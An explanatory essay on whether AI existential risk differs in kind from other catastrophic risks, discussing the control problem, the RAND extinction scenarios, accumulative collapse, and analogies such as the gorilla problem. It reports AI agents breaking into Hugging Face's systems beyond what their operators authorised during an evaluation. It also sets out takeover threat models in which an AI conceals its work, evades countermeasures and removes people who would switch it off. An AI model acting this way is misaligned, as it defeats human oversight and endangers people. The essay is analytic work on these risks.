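# Whether AI existential risk is a distinct category in risk assessment and ethics

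## What would make AI existential risk a category of its own?

AI existential risk is the risk that artificial intelligence ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

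The sentence is about priority. People could sign it whether they believed that AI was another item on a familiar list of risks or that it was unlike anything else on the list, just as a doctor may treat a stroke and a stab wound as equally urgent without thinking they are the same kind of condition. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger claim, that the risk is "on Scale with Nuclear War", but this is still a claim about size. In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, used pandemics and nuclear weapons to argue for early preparation, saying that the public had ignored pandemics before COVID-19 and that governments had cooperated to reduce the danger of nuclear war. Neither comparison concerns how AI would cause harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the list of signatories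 as a reason to take the warnings seriously, which is fair, but the signatories' standing has little bearing on how to classify the risk.

### Existential, extinction and global catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of very great worldwide harm from which recovery may still be possible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a death toll of 50 to 100 million for the 1918 influenza pandemic, from which the world recovered. Extinction risk is the risk that no humans survive. Existential risk includes both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of what their future could have held.

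In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, and a recession in one country is a local one. Death is terminal for a person, and so is a lifetime in prison, because it wrecks the life that the person wanted to lead. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defines them as risks whose adverse outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its ...".

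Bostrom argued that the risks in that box should be treated separately. People learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by living through many of them, and nobody can learn that way from a disaster that can happen only once. The argument has force, but it applies to nuclear war and engineered viruses as much as to AI. In the same paper, he ranked the sudden routes to extinction by rough probability, as a basis for discussion. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and just ahead of a genetically engineered pathogen. AI thus entered this literature as one risk among several, and showing that it is a category of its own takes a further argument that applies to AI but not to the others.

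In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He does not mean "humanity" to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*, as a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* shows. He divides existential catastrophes into extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form.

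Both definitions rest on "potential", which is hard to define precisely. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers the reading on which humanity's potential is the value of the best future still open to it. She finds two faults with this reading. First, hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible, so potential in this sense might never fall. Second, if a totalitarian regime took over the world and had only about a 1% chance of ever being overthrown, the best future would remain open, but good futures would be less likely, and most people would say that the catastrophe had already happened.

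Greaves therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe by expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An event C qualifies if it permanently removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future:

E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

Here V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90%, and would accept 50%. Some invented numbers show the difference between the two readings. If a flourishing future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a lasting dictatorship 5, and humanity had an 80% chance of flourishing and a 20% chance of extinction before the takeover, the expected value was 80. After the takeover, it is 1% of 100 plus 99% of 5, or just under 6. The best possible future is still worth 100, but about 93% of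 the expected value is gone.

Greaves interprets the "if" in the formula counterfactually. She asks what would follow if C happened, holding fixed whatever C does not cause, an operation philosophers call counterfactual imaging. Simply updating the probabilities on C would sometimes pick out the wrong event. In her example, powerful AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only the inner circle knows this until the public finds out years later. Updating on the discovery would lower expected value enough for the discovery itself to qualify as an existential catastrophe, even though it only revealed the damage done by the takeover. With imaging, the definition counts the takeover as the catastrophe instead.

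The formula doesn't refer to a cause, so an asteroid, a virus and a machine qualify on the same terms, provided that premature extinction is very bad. Greaves assumes for convenience that it is, but some theories of population ethics reject this assumption.

### What AI might do, and to what

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Bostrom (2002) gives the example of a superintelligence that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that an AI system could cause a catastrophe without being hostile or conscious, because more resources, continued operation and freedom of action can help it complete almost any task. A system may therefore seek these things even when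 nobody gave it those aims. Whether it does depends on how its developers built it and on the constraints around it.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain control. It often appears together with misalignment, but each can occur alone. Operators may still be able to switch off a misaligned program and repair it. People might also lose control of systems that work as intended, by handing over one decision after another until no institution is left that could take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this gradual process as a path to permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it, perhaps while remaining alive and prosperous. They add that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep the right and the practical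 ability to reverse it. The prosperous but powerless outcome is also a hard case for Greaves's formula, under which it counts as an existential catastrophe only if much of the future's value depended on people being able to steer the future.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general worry as a gap between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. They concede that there is no agreed way to measure either side of the gap, and that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate. They also insist on distinguishing between the possible outcomes. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption falls far short of showing that it could kill everyone, because people live in scattered places and can adapt. An argument that AI could cause extinction has to explain why neither would leave survivors.

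Disaster researchers break risk down into hazard (the source of harm), exposure (what lies in its path) and vulnerability (how easily the exposed things are harmed). When a river floods, the water is the hazard and the houses on the flood plain are the exposure. Their vulnerability depends on whether they stand on stilts and whether anyone sounds a warning. Risk is the product of the three factors, so it is zero if any one of them is zero. For example, even the largest flood endangers nobody on an empty plain. Planners can reduce any of the three factors by holding water back upstream, forbidding building near the river, or raising the houses.

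Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply the same product to existential risk, though only as a scheme, since nobody has units for multiplying the factors. They argue that the field concentrates on hazards and neglects the other two factors, and so misses slow, undramatic ways a civilisation could fail. They allow an exception for hazards so large that the state of society hardly matters, such as a physics experiment that makes this region of space uninhabitable. Much of the disagreement about AI is about whether it falls under that exception. If a superintelligent system could defeat any society, however well prepared, then only work on the system itself will help. If AI is more like the flood, secure computer networks and competent institutions also reduce the danger.

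AI can also raise or lower the risk from other hazards. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI-enhanced surveillance, which might catch someone engineering a pandemic. The same tools might give a totalitarian regime accurate information on whom to repress. They might also destabilize nuclear deterrence by exposing forces that were safe because no enemy could find them. In the nuclear case AI is a risk amplifier, meaning that it makes another hazard more likely or worse without directly causing the harm, which would come from the weapons.

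### Four senses of "distinct"

People who call AI risk distinct may mean that AI causes harm in a way that other hazards do not. An obvious candidate for this causal sense of distinctness is that an AI system can pursue a goal, unlike a flood. Showing that AI can cause enormous harm is not enough to establish a causal difference. Nor is showing that AI can help someone start a pandemic, because the pathogen would still spread as any other pathogen does.

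The evidential sense concerns how anyone can know how likely a catastrophe is. Engineers estimate the likelihood of floods from river records, and Bostrom reported that a body at least a kilometre across strikes the Earth about once every half a million years. No AI takeover has occurred. Ord and others have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, but it is an open question whether their figures mean the same thing as a flood statistic.

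AI existential risk may be ethically distinct because AI could leave other beings in humanity's place, which a virus would not do. The human lives lost to extinction would be the same whatever the cause. Greaves argues that replacement by artificial beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that they too are intelligent and sentient. Even a takeover by AI without sentience might not be a catastrophe if the AI then created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

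In the practical sense, AI existential risk would be a category of its own if the institutions and methods used to manage other dangers would not work for it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI's consequences to those of nuclear technology and recommends familiar measures, including outside audits, incident reporting and export controls. The main difference it finds is how the two technologies spread. Fission needs rare materials and complex plants, whereas anyone can copy a model cheaply once its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are public. So two equally grave dangers could still need different kinds of control.

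A risk can be unusual in one of these senses and ordinary in another. An asteroid strike has its own cause and its own remedy, which Bostrom describes as a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb to divert the object, but the loss would be the same as in any other sudden extinction. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. There were no earlier tests to consult, so the evidence had to come from physics alone, and physicists now know that the outcome was impossible. Managing the risk was much less unusual, since one project controlled the hazard and could check for it before going ahead.

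The four answers may differ for AI too, so showing that AI is unusual in one respect does not show that it is unusual in the others. Researchers also have no standard way of classifying AI risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys existing classifications and calls them "fairly subjective". Some sort risks by who or what is at fault, such as malicious users, careless organisations or the AI itself. One separates decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society until it collapses. A philosopher comparing losses might reasonably sort the same dangers differently from a civil servant assigning responsibilities.

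Part of the disagreement comes from the field's history. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) distinguish three waves of research on existential risk. The first grew out of hopes that technology would transform the human condition. The second drew on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a central moral concern in present decisions. The third borrows from disaster studies and environmental science and looks at how global systems fail. They do not claim that each wave replaced the one before, and researchers often move between them.

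Four positions on AI run through the debate, and some people combine parts of them:

- AI risk differs in kind from every other danger, because a capable system could pursue its own goals against the people trying to stop it.
- AI is one grave risk among several, to rank beside pandemics and nuclear war and to compare with them on the same terms.
- AI is mainly an amplifier, and the harm will come through wars, pandemics and failing institutions that AI makes likelier or worse.
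- AI is a technology like earlier ones, and regulators, courts and engineers can manage it by ordinary means.

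## Does AI threaten humanity in a way other hazards cannot?

People who think that AI risk differs in kind usually start from how the harm would come about. A sufficiently capable AI system might look for weaknesses in people's defences and prepare for defences that do not exist yet. Most hazards do not respond to the people in their path. A river does not look for gaps in the sandbags, and a virus changes only by blind mutation, so it cannot prepare for a vaccine that nobody has made yet.

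The argument that AI poses a distinct threat concerns a system with a goal, meaning only that it picks actions that make some outcome more likely. If the system can predict what people will do, it can prepare for their attempts to stop it before they begin, for instance by concealing its work. If a countermeasure succeeds anyway, the system can switch to another method. If the catastrophe leaves survivors, it can keep acting against them. Other hazards tend to weaken at this point, since an asteroid hits once and an epidemic fades as it runs out of people to infect.

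The point about survivors matters most, because extinction is hard to cause without aiming at it. Nuclear war, climate change and even a terrible natural pandemic would probably leave some people alive. A pathogen engineered to kill everyone might not, and it may well be easier to make than a highly capable AI system. But hardly anyone is trying to make such a pathogen, whereas companies spend billions of dollars a year on more capable AI. Those who rank AI above every other danger also argue that a powerful enough system would come to aim at human extinction by default, as a step towards almost any other goal.

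An AI system might not have reason to kill everyone in order to achieve its goal. Suppose a system runs a steelworks and aims only to maximise its profit. Killing everyone would be one of the riskiest plans available, and would leave the steelworks without customers. Seizing an iron mine, or even a country, would be less risky. The usual reply is that people who stayed free could build a rival system, so the first system would have reason to take away their freedom. If humanity never regained its freedom, that would be an existential catastrophe, but not extinction. The reply is therefore a better argument that AI could cause a permanent loss of human control than that it could cause extinction.

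Armies and terrorists also take the four steps: they have goals, anticipate defences, adapt to them and hunt survivors. Agency distinguishes AI from floods and viruses, but not from nuclear war, which people would start and fight. For AI to differ from human enemies as well, it would have to be able to overpower all of humanity and then carry on without it, which no army can do because armies consist of people.

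### The control problem

Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, examine three reasons for thinking that AI could end humanity: people might lose control of it, countries might race to build it, and somebody might use it as a weapon. They think only the first is new. Many technologies have become weapons or set off arms races, but the control problem, they write, "did not exist before we began building intelligent systems". Because defenders of the argument rarely write it out, Vold and Harris do so themselves. In outline:

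1. People could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence.
2. They might be unable to control such a system.
3. A system's intelligence does not fix its goals, so this uncontrollable system could have goals at odds with human values.
4. AI systems are likely to converge on certain sub-goals that harm human interests.
5. People could therefore build an AI system that threatens humanity's existence.

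Vold and Harris use "decisive strategic advantage" to mean abilities well above the human level in domains that matter. Bostrom used the phrase for something stronger, the capacity for world domination. The traditional route to such an advantage is an intelligence explosion, an idea I. J. Good put forward in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. The philosopher David Chalmers listed obstacles that might prevent this, such as scarce resources or diminishing returns to each improvement. Vold and Harris conclude that an explosion is neither inevitable nor impossible. Some later writers think the argument doesn't need an explosion, because people have plenty of reasons to keep improving AI themselves. Even a system with narrow skills could be dangerous if it controlled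 stock markets or made military decisions.

To support the second premise, writers often point to human power over gorillas, but Vold and Harris also offer evidence from existing machines. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with some moves that its engineers had not foreseen and struggled to interpret. If experts cannot predict a system's behaviour, they may notice a problem too late to intervene. The example is suggestive at best, since the engineers could have switched AlphaGo off mid-game.

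The third premise rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has objected that a superintelligence would be better than people at moral reasoning, and so would be benevolent. Defenders of the thesis answer that "intelligence" here means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. They also appeal to David Hume's point that no one can derive what ought to be done from facts alone. On this view, a system could know everything about human suffering and still have no reason to prevent it.

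Vold and Harris illustrate the danger with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. It invents a fast-acting catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. In a more everyday case, a robot vacuum cleaner that scores points for collecting dirt learns to dump the same dirt and collect it again. Vold and Harris note that it isn't obvious whether such behaviour in simple systems is evidence about advanced ones.

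The word "likely" appears only in the argument's fourth premise, and the conclusion is only that a dangerous system is possible. Vold and Harris call the risk very low-probability and say it depends on what an advanced system would be motivated to do and how far it could change the physical world. This is their judgement, since they said at the outset that they would not assign probabilities. They were writing in 2021, when they could still describe AI systems as limited to particular domains.

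They also regard the risk as indirect. A direct existential risk kills everyone, as a burst of gamma rays might, while an indirect one takes away what people need to survive. In their scenarios, an AI system destroys habitats or resources for its own purposes, and people die as a side effect. They also discuss a system that wipes people out to stop them from interfering, which would be a direct risk, but object that such deliberate malice seems to require something like consciousness. This objection is hard to reconcile with their earlier point that the control problem does not depend on consciousness. A chess program captures a piece that threatens its king without being aware of anything, and an AI system could likewise remove people who threatened to switch it off.

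The other two reasons lead back to familiar dangers. In a close race, a team that pauses to make its system safe may lose its lead, so competitors have an incentive to skip safety work. AI could also unsettle nuclear deterrence by exposing a country's hidden forces, or by making the country wrongly believe that an enemy could find them. In both cases AI contributes to a catastrophe whose direct cause is a loss of control or a nuclear war. Autonomous weapons fit the same pattern. Geoffrey Hinton once imagined killer drones somehow learning to operate without their controllers, and Vold and Harris observe that this would take either a hacker or a malfunction. Hacking the drones would be ordinary misuse, while a malfunction that ended in runaway self-improvement would be the control problem again.

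### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer, a scientist and one of its three researchers, explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They supposed that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for any tool at an AI's disposal to reach them all. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction, and they asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

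The RAND researchers began with nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways they thought AI might cause a launch: a government could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the people making those decisions with propaganda or false technical data, or it could take control of the weapons through computer networks. None of these led to extinction. Vermeer writes that even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland.

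Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Leaving only 8,000 would require killing 99.9999%. The researchers still thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to 100%. An AI would then have to find the isolated communities that the disease had missed. The Sociable quotes the researchers as saying they could not establish whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

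The third route was malicious geoengineering, which meant manufacturing gases with an extreme warming effect until the Earth became uninhabitable. This was the surest way the team found of killing everyone, and they called it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". But they added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

According to the report, an AI would need four things to be a real extinction threat:

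- the objective of causing human extinction
- integration with key systems that act on the physical world
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection

Running without human maintainers may be the hardest of these for an AI. In the pathogen scenario, the researchers expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, stopping the AI before it could reach the last survivors. They concluded that extinction was implausible on any of the three routes unless some actor was seeking it, and that even such an actor would face severe constraints. They did allow that hazards could combine. A somewhat less lethal pathogen could still lead to extinction if nuclear strikes then hit the places where people had survived, and a small remaining population would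 be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The study is useful because it replaces a general fear with steps that people can check. But its hypothesis was lenient. A danger can be serious without being conclusive, and failing to find proof of extinction shows only that the case is unproven. The need for intent also doesn't settle the matter for Vold and Harris's scenarios. An AI powerful enough to use up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen would not have to target anyone, though it would need powers far beyond any that RAND considered.

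### Is the AI or the pathogen the hazard?

In all three of RAND's routes, people would die from radiation, disease or heat, which were already recognized hazards. Someone who thinks that AI merely amplifies other risks could accept the whole study and point out that it never describes AI killing people directly.

This is partly a result of the design, since the team chose its three routes because people already regarded them as existential risks. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation based in Amsterdam, complained in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the researchers gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to these methods. It compared the exercise to trying to look inside a mind much cleverer than one's own. The criticism is fair but hard to act on. One reader replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the obvious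 first step would be to name a strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory's post does not name one, and an argument that relies on methods nobody can describe is very hard to test.

The Observatory's better objection was that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, so killing roughly 0.01% of the population was enough to change who controlled the country. An AI that took power this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. The example has limits. The bombing worked because a large army stood behind it, and the occupation ended when other armies drove the Germans out. Still, the example shows that RAND's standard, the immediate death of every person, leaves out the scenario that many people who worry about AI have in mind.

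In RAND's pathogen scenario, either the pathogen or the AI can be classified as the hazard, depending on whether one is classifying the means of harm or the agent using it. Both classifications are correct, but the question here is whether the AI would add something the pathogen could not. It would do more than make a pandemic more likely, because it would choose the diseases, combine them with other weapons and go after the people who escaped.

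Still, a well-equipped group of human fanatics could in principle do all of this too. They would also need the objective, access to physical systems and skill at deception. The only requirement peculiar to AI is the ability to operate without human maintainers. At present, needing this ability is a weakness, because a data centre cannot repair its own power supply, whereas people can grow their own food. AI would have an advantage here only if machines could maintain themselves.

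### Catastrophe by accumulation

The argument so far assumes a single powerful system that turns against humanity. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller AI harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She objects to treating existential risks and social risks as separate subjects. Hinton, for example, said in 2023 that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who studies AI's social harms, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. If harms such as disinformation and mass surveillance can accumulate into a catastrophe, it is a mistake to separate the two kinds of risk.

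To explain how this could happen, Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A small disturbance, such as an error in one AI model, spreads to connected parts of the system, as the failure of one power station can bring down a grid. Feedback amplifies the disturbance as other systems build on the faulty output or react to it. Eventually the whole system may cross a threshold and change abruptly. She applies this to the economy, politics and the military, where trouble in one tends to spread to the others.

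She illustrates the process with an imaginary world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of global wealth. AI-generated fakes have made it almost impossible to tell true reports from false ones, household devices are easy to hack, and people censor themselves because they are constantly watched. None of these problems alone would end civilisation. Then a cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. The already unstable markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer believe any official source refuse to cooperate with attempts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

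In the decisive case, the danger begins with one superintelligent system that can reach nearly every part of society. It acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing counteracts this growth. In the accumulative case, many different AI systems each affect part of society, and the danger comes from their combined effects.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without anything like extinction. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption spreads quickly, but the catastrophe she describes must also be irreversible, and societies recovered from COVID-19. Her scenario ends with recovery extremely hard and permanent collapse possible, but she does not explain why the survivors could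 not rebuild over the following centuries.

A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and gives regulators a reason to watch for warning signs. She also calls for simulations to test her hypothesis. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* quotes her as writing that the hypothesis needs further substantiation, but that there is "no inherent reason" to think it less likely than the decisive view. The lack of such a reason is not evidence for either hypothesis.

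If Kasirzadeh is right, AI is less distinctive than the decisive hypothesis suggests. She compares the accumulative process to the build-up of greenhouse gases and of nuclear arsenals, where additions that each look minor add up to a dangerous total. Her scenario doesn't require an AI system to foresee what people will do or to pursue them. The risk could be just as grave, but climate scientists and financial regulators would already be familiar with its mechanism.

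### AI as a risk amplifier

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, go further by leaving out future superintelligence altogether. They ask how AI systems that existed or soon would could make known existential risks worse. They take the term "existential risk factor" from Ord, and it means much the same as risk amplifier. Ord's standard example is a war between great powers, which might not itself end humanity but could lead the countries involved to build or use weapons that would.

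One account traces AI's influence along two main paths. The first is power. Rivalry over AI could damage relations between countries and divert money and attention from other dangers. Large technology companies can also resist governments that try to regulate them. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search service. The second path is information. Recommendation systems that maximise the time people spend online tend to promote angry and divisive material, which makes it harder for a society to agree on the facts and act on them.

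Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen then take the established risks in turn. Tension between nuclear powers raises the chance of a first strike. In a pandemic, false stories about vaccines weaken the public response, and AI may also help someone design a pathogen. Misinformation also slows action on climate change, and AI adds to climate change directly through the energy it uses. They cite an estimate that training one language model emitted 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. They expect AI to have almost no effect on natural hazards such as asteroids, beyond the general weakening of politics. That exception supports their case, because an amplifier should have little effect on a hazard that human behaviour does not influence.

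The emissions figure also shows how uneven the evidence is. The link between AI and carbon dioxide is direct and measurable, but a few hundred tonnes are trivial on a planetary scale. The pathways that might matter most, such as an arms race that ends in nuclear war, are chains of possible events. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen claim only that these pathways exist. They do not estimate how much risk the pathways add, and they deliberately leave aside the ways AI might reduce risk, so their paper does not establish whether AI makes the world more dangerous on balance.

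They also include misaligned general AI among the established sources of risk, and suggest that competition today could make it more dangerous by encouraging developers to neglect safety. They warn that AI surveillance could help keep a repressive regime in power permanently. This would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if nobody used a bomb or a virus, though people would still be running the regime. So a person can believe both that AI amplifies other risks today and that a future system could pose a risk of its own.

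### The attack on Hugging Face

Until recently, nearly all the evidence about AI systems that pursue their own course against people's wishes came from thought experiments and toy cases like the vacuum cleaner. But in July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills.

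OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on the incident. The agents had acted together and gone beyond what their operators had authorised.

This supports the premise about agency. The agents cooperated to attack a target outside their assigned task. Like the robot that dumps its dirt to collect it again, they did something nobody had intended, but they did it on a real company's computers. Unintended behaviour is harder to dismiss as a quirk of simple systems when much more capable ones show it too.

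The incident provides very little evidence about extinction risk, because the agents met none of RAND's four requirements. They broke into a company's computers, but they did not try to kill anyone and were far from running factories or drones. They depended on machines that people maintained, and they were detected. The evaluation was also a test of hacking, so the agents were already hacking when they went too far. The incident therefore does not show that an agent given an ordinary office task would do the same.

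### What has to be true

The causal claim holds only if a capable AI system would keep goals that conflict with human survival or control despite its developers' attempts to correct them. If developers can reliably correct such goals, the remaining danger is that people will misuse AI, as they misuse other weapons. The system must also be able to defeat organised resistance, including from defenders with their own AI systems. A system that cannot do this may still be a terrible enemy, but it would not threaten humanity in a way that hostile states cannot.

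To cause extinction, an AI system would also have to reach scattered survivors and keep its electricity and hardware running after the people who maintain them had died. Otherwise it might kill billions and then stop working. Permanent disempowerment does not require this, because a system in control could keep people alive to do the maintenance, but people who worry about that outcome need to explain why nobody could ever take control back. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can act together in ways their operators did not authorise. Nobody has yet seen an AI system that could defeat organised human resistance or survive without human help, so those premises still rest on argument.

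## What do the analogies for AI risk show?

People who ask whether an AI system could overpower humanity often compare AI to a cleverer species (as humans are to gorillas), an alien civilisation, a bomb, a virus or a company. The first two comparisons suggest a danger different in kind from other risks, while the last three suggest one that governments have some practice in handling.

An argument from analogy starts from properties that a familiar case (the source) shares with a less familiar one (the target), and concludes that they probably share another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) includes an example from 1785, when the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets because they resemble the Earth. They orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid was right about these similarities, but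 they are not enough to make a planet habitable.

The shared property has to be relevant, which usually means that it helps to produce the outcome. The philosopher Mary Hesse required such a causal link. Paul Bartha later proposed a broader test, in which the source must contain a clear connection between the shared properties and the outcome, and we must not know of any difference that would break this connection in the target. Overall resemblance is a poor substitute for relevance. For example, microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but life was more likely then because cold works against it.

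Hesse's requirement may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, and guessed correctly that metal points would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and this one. But he could propose an experiment to check his guess. Nobody could safely run such a test on a superintelligent system, so an analogy for AI has to rely more on explaining why the outcome should carry over. Even a good analogy may show only that a possibility deserves investigation, not that it is likely.

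### Gorillas and chimpanzees

The best-known comparison is the gorilla problem, which Russell described in *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The gorilla problem is whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines.

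A more explicit version is often called the second species argument. Humans dominate other animals because they are better at thinking and coordinating with one another. Advanced AI would in effect be another species with superior abilities, so it would dominate humans in the same way.

The shared property is a large gap in ability, but this gap may not explain human dominance. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't rule over them. A person raised without language or tools would be no match for a gorilla, which suggests that people owe their power to a culture that passes on what earlier generations learned. This weakens the claim that individual intelligence leads to dominance, but it offers little reassurance about AI. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and copies of a model can share information almost instantly. If human power comes from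 culture, AI systems may acquire that source of power too.

The main disanalogy is that gorillas had no part in designing humans. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) points out that the gorillas' ancestors produced their rivals by chance, whereas people are developing AI on purpose. Developers choose the training data, test the systems, and can decide not to build them. Whether this difference defeats the analogy depends on how much control it gives developers over a system's goals. They start with a random network and adjust it repeatedly until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they often don't understand the resulting mechanism. This gives them far more influence than gorillas had over humans, but less than an engineer has over a bridge. The gorilla case provides no evidence about whether that influence is enough, because gorillas never tried to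 shape human goals.

Gorillas have also survived human dominance. People have killed many of them and cleared much of their forest, but some people work hard to protect them. The analogy therefore supports predictions of a permanent loss of control better than predictions of human extinction. Even then, the weaker side can sometimes regain control, as most colonies eventually did by becoming independent. But colonial powers depended on local labour and had to answer to voters at home, whereas an AI system might do neither.

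Russell used chimpanzees to make a separate point in September 2026, when he told AFP, for *Doomsday tech* (2026), that they probably could not list all the ways in which humans might wipe them out, and that people are in the same position towards a superintelligent AI. This supports the Existential Risk Observatory's complaint about the RAND study, since failing to think of a route to extinction is weak evidence that there isn't one. But people, unlike chimpanzees, can use physics to work out some limits that apply to any agent, however clever, such as how much energy a process needs. The comparison could also be used to defend almost any prediction about a superior mind, including that it would find ways to help us that we can't imagine. Russell doesn't rely entirely on the comparison. He also names routes that people can examine, including new pathogens and the hacking of nuclear early-warning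 systems, and he stresses that his fears about extinction do not concern current AI systems.

### The arrival of aliens

In a 2013 talk to a non-scientific audience in London, Russell named five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including a visit from a superior alien civilisation and the invention of superintelligent AI. He asked his listeners to imagine a message from the aliens saying they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought this would cause pandemonium, yet the prospect of superintelligent AI had caused hardly any reaction. In a later, joking version of the analogy, humanity answers the aliens with an out-of-office email.

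An alien visit and the arrival of superintelligence would both bring something more capable than people, with plans people do not know. But nobody has met an alien civilisation, so there is no observed outcome to apply to AI. Russell's example works as a test of consistency. Someone who would want governments to prepare for aliens, and who believes that superintelligence is coming, needs a reason for not wanting governments to prepare for AI.

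Russell himself gives one possible reason when he notes that AI, unlike aliens, is something "over which we have some say". Developers can change or cancel what they are building, so a bad outcome is less certain and the analogy is weaker as a forecast. But the analogy becomes a stronger argument for acting now, because people have a better chance of influencing a system during its development than a fleet already on its way.

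AI systems may also be less foreign than aliens, because they learn from human language. Some researchers distrust this familiarity and compare a chatbot to a shoggoth wearing a friendly mask. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. The comparison illustrates a worry about what training produces, but evidence for that worry has to come from studying the models.

### The treatment of farmed animals

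A darker comparison is with how humans treat animals they have complete power over. People usually confine hens and pigs because it makes eggs and meat cheaper and the animals cannot resist, not out of hatred. An AI system with the same power over people might treat them as harshly, for equally impersonal reasons.

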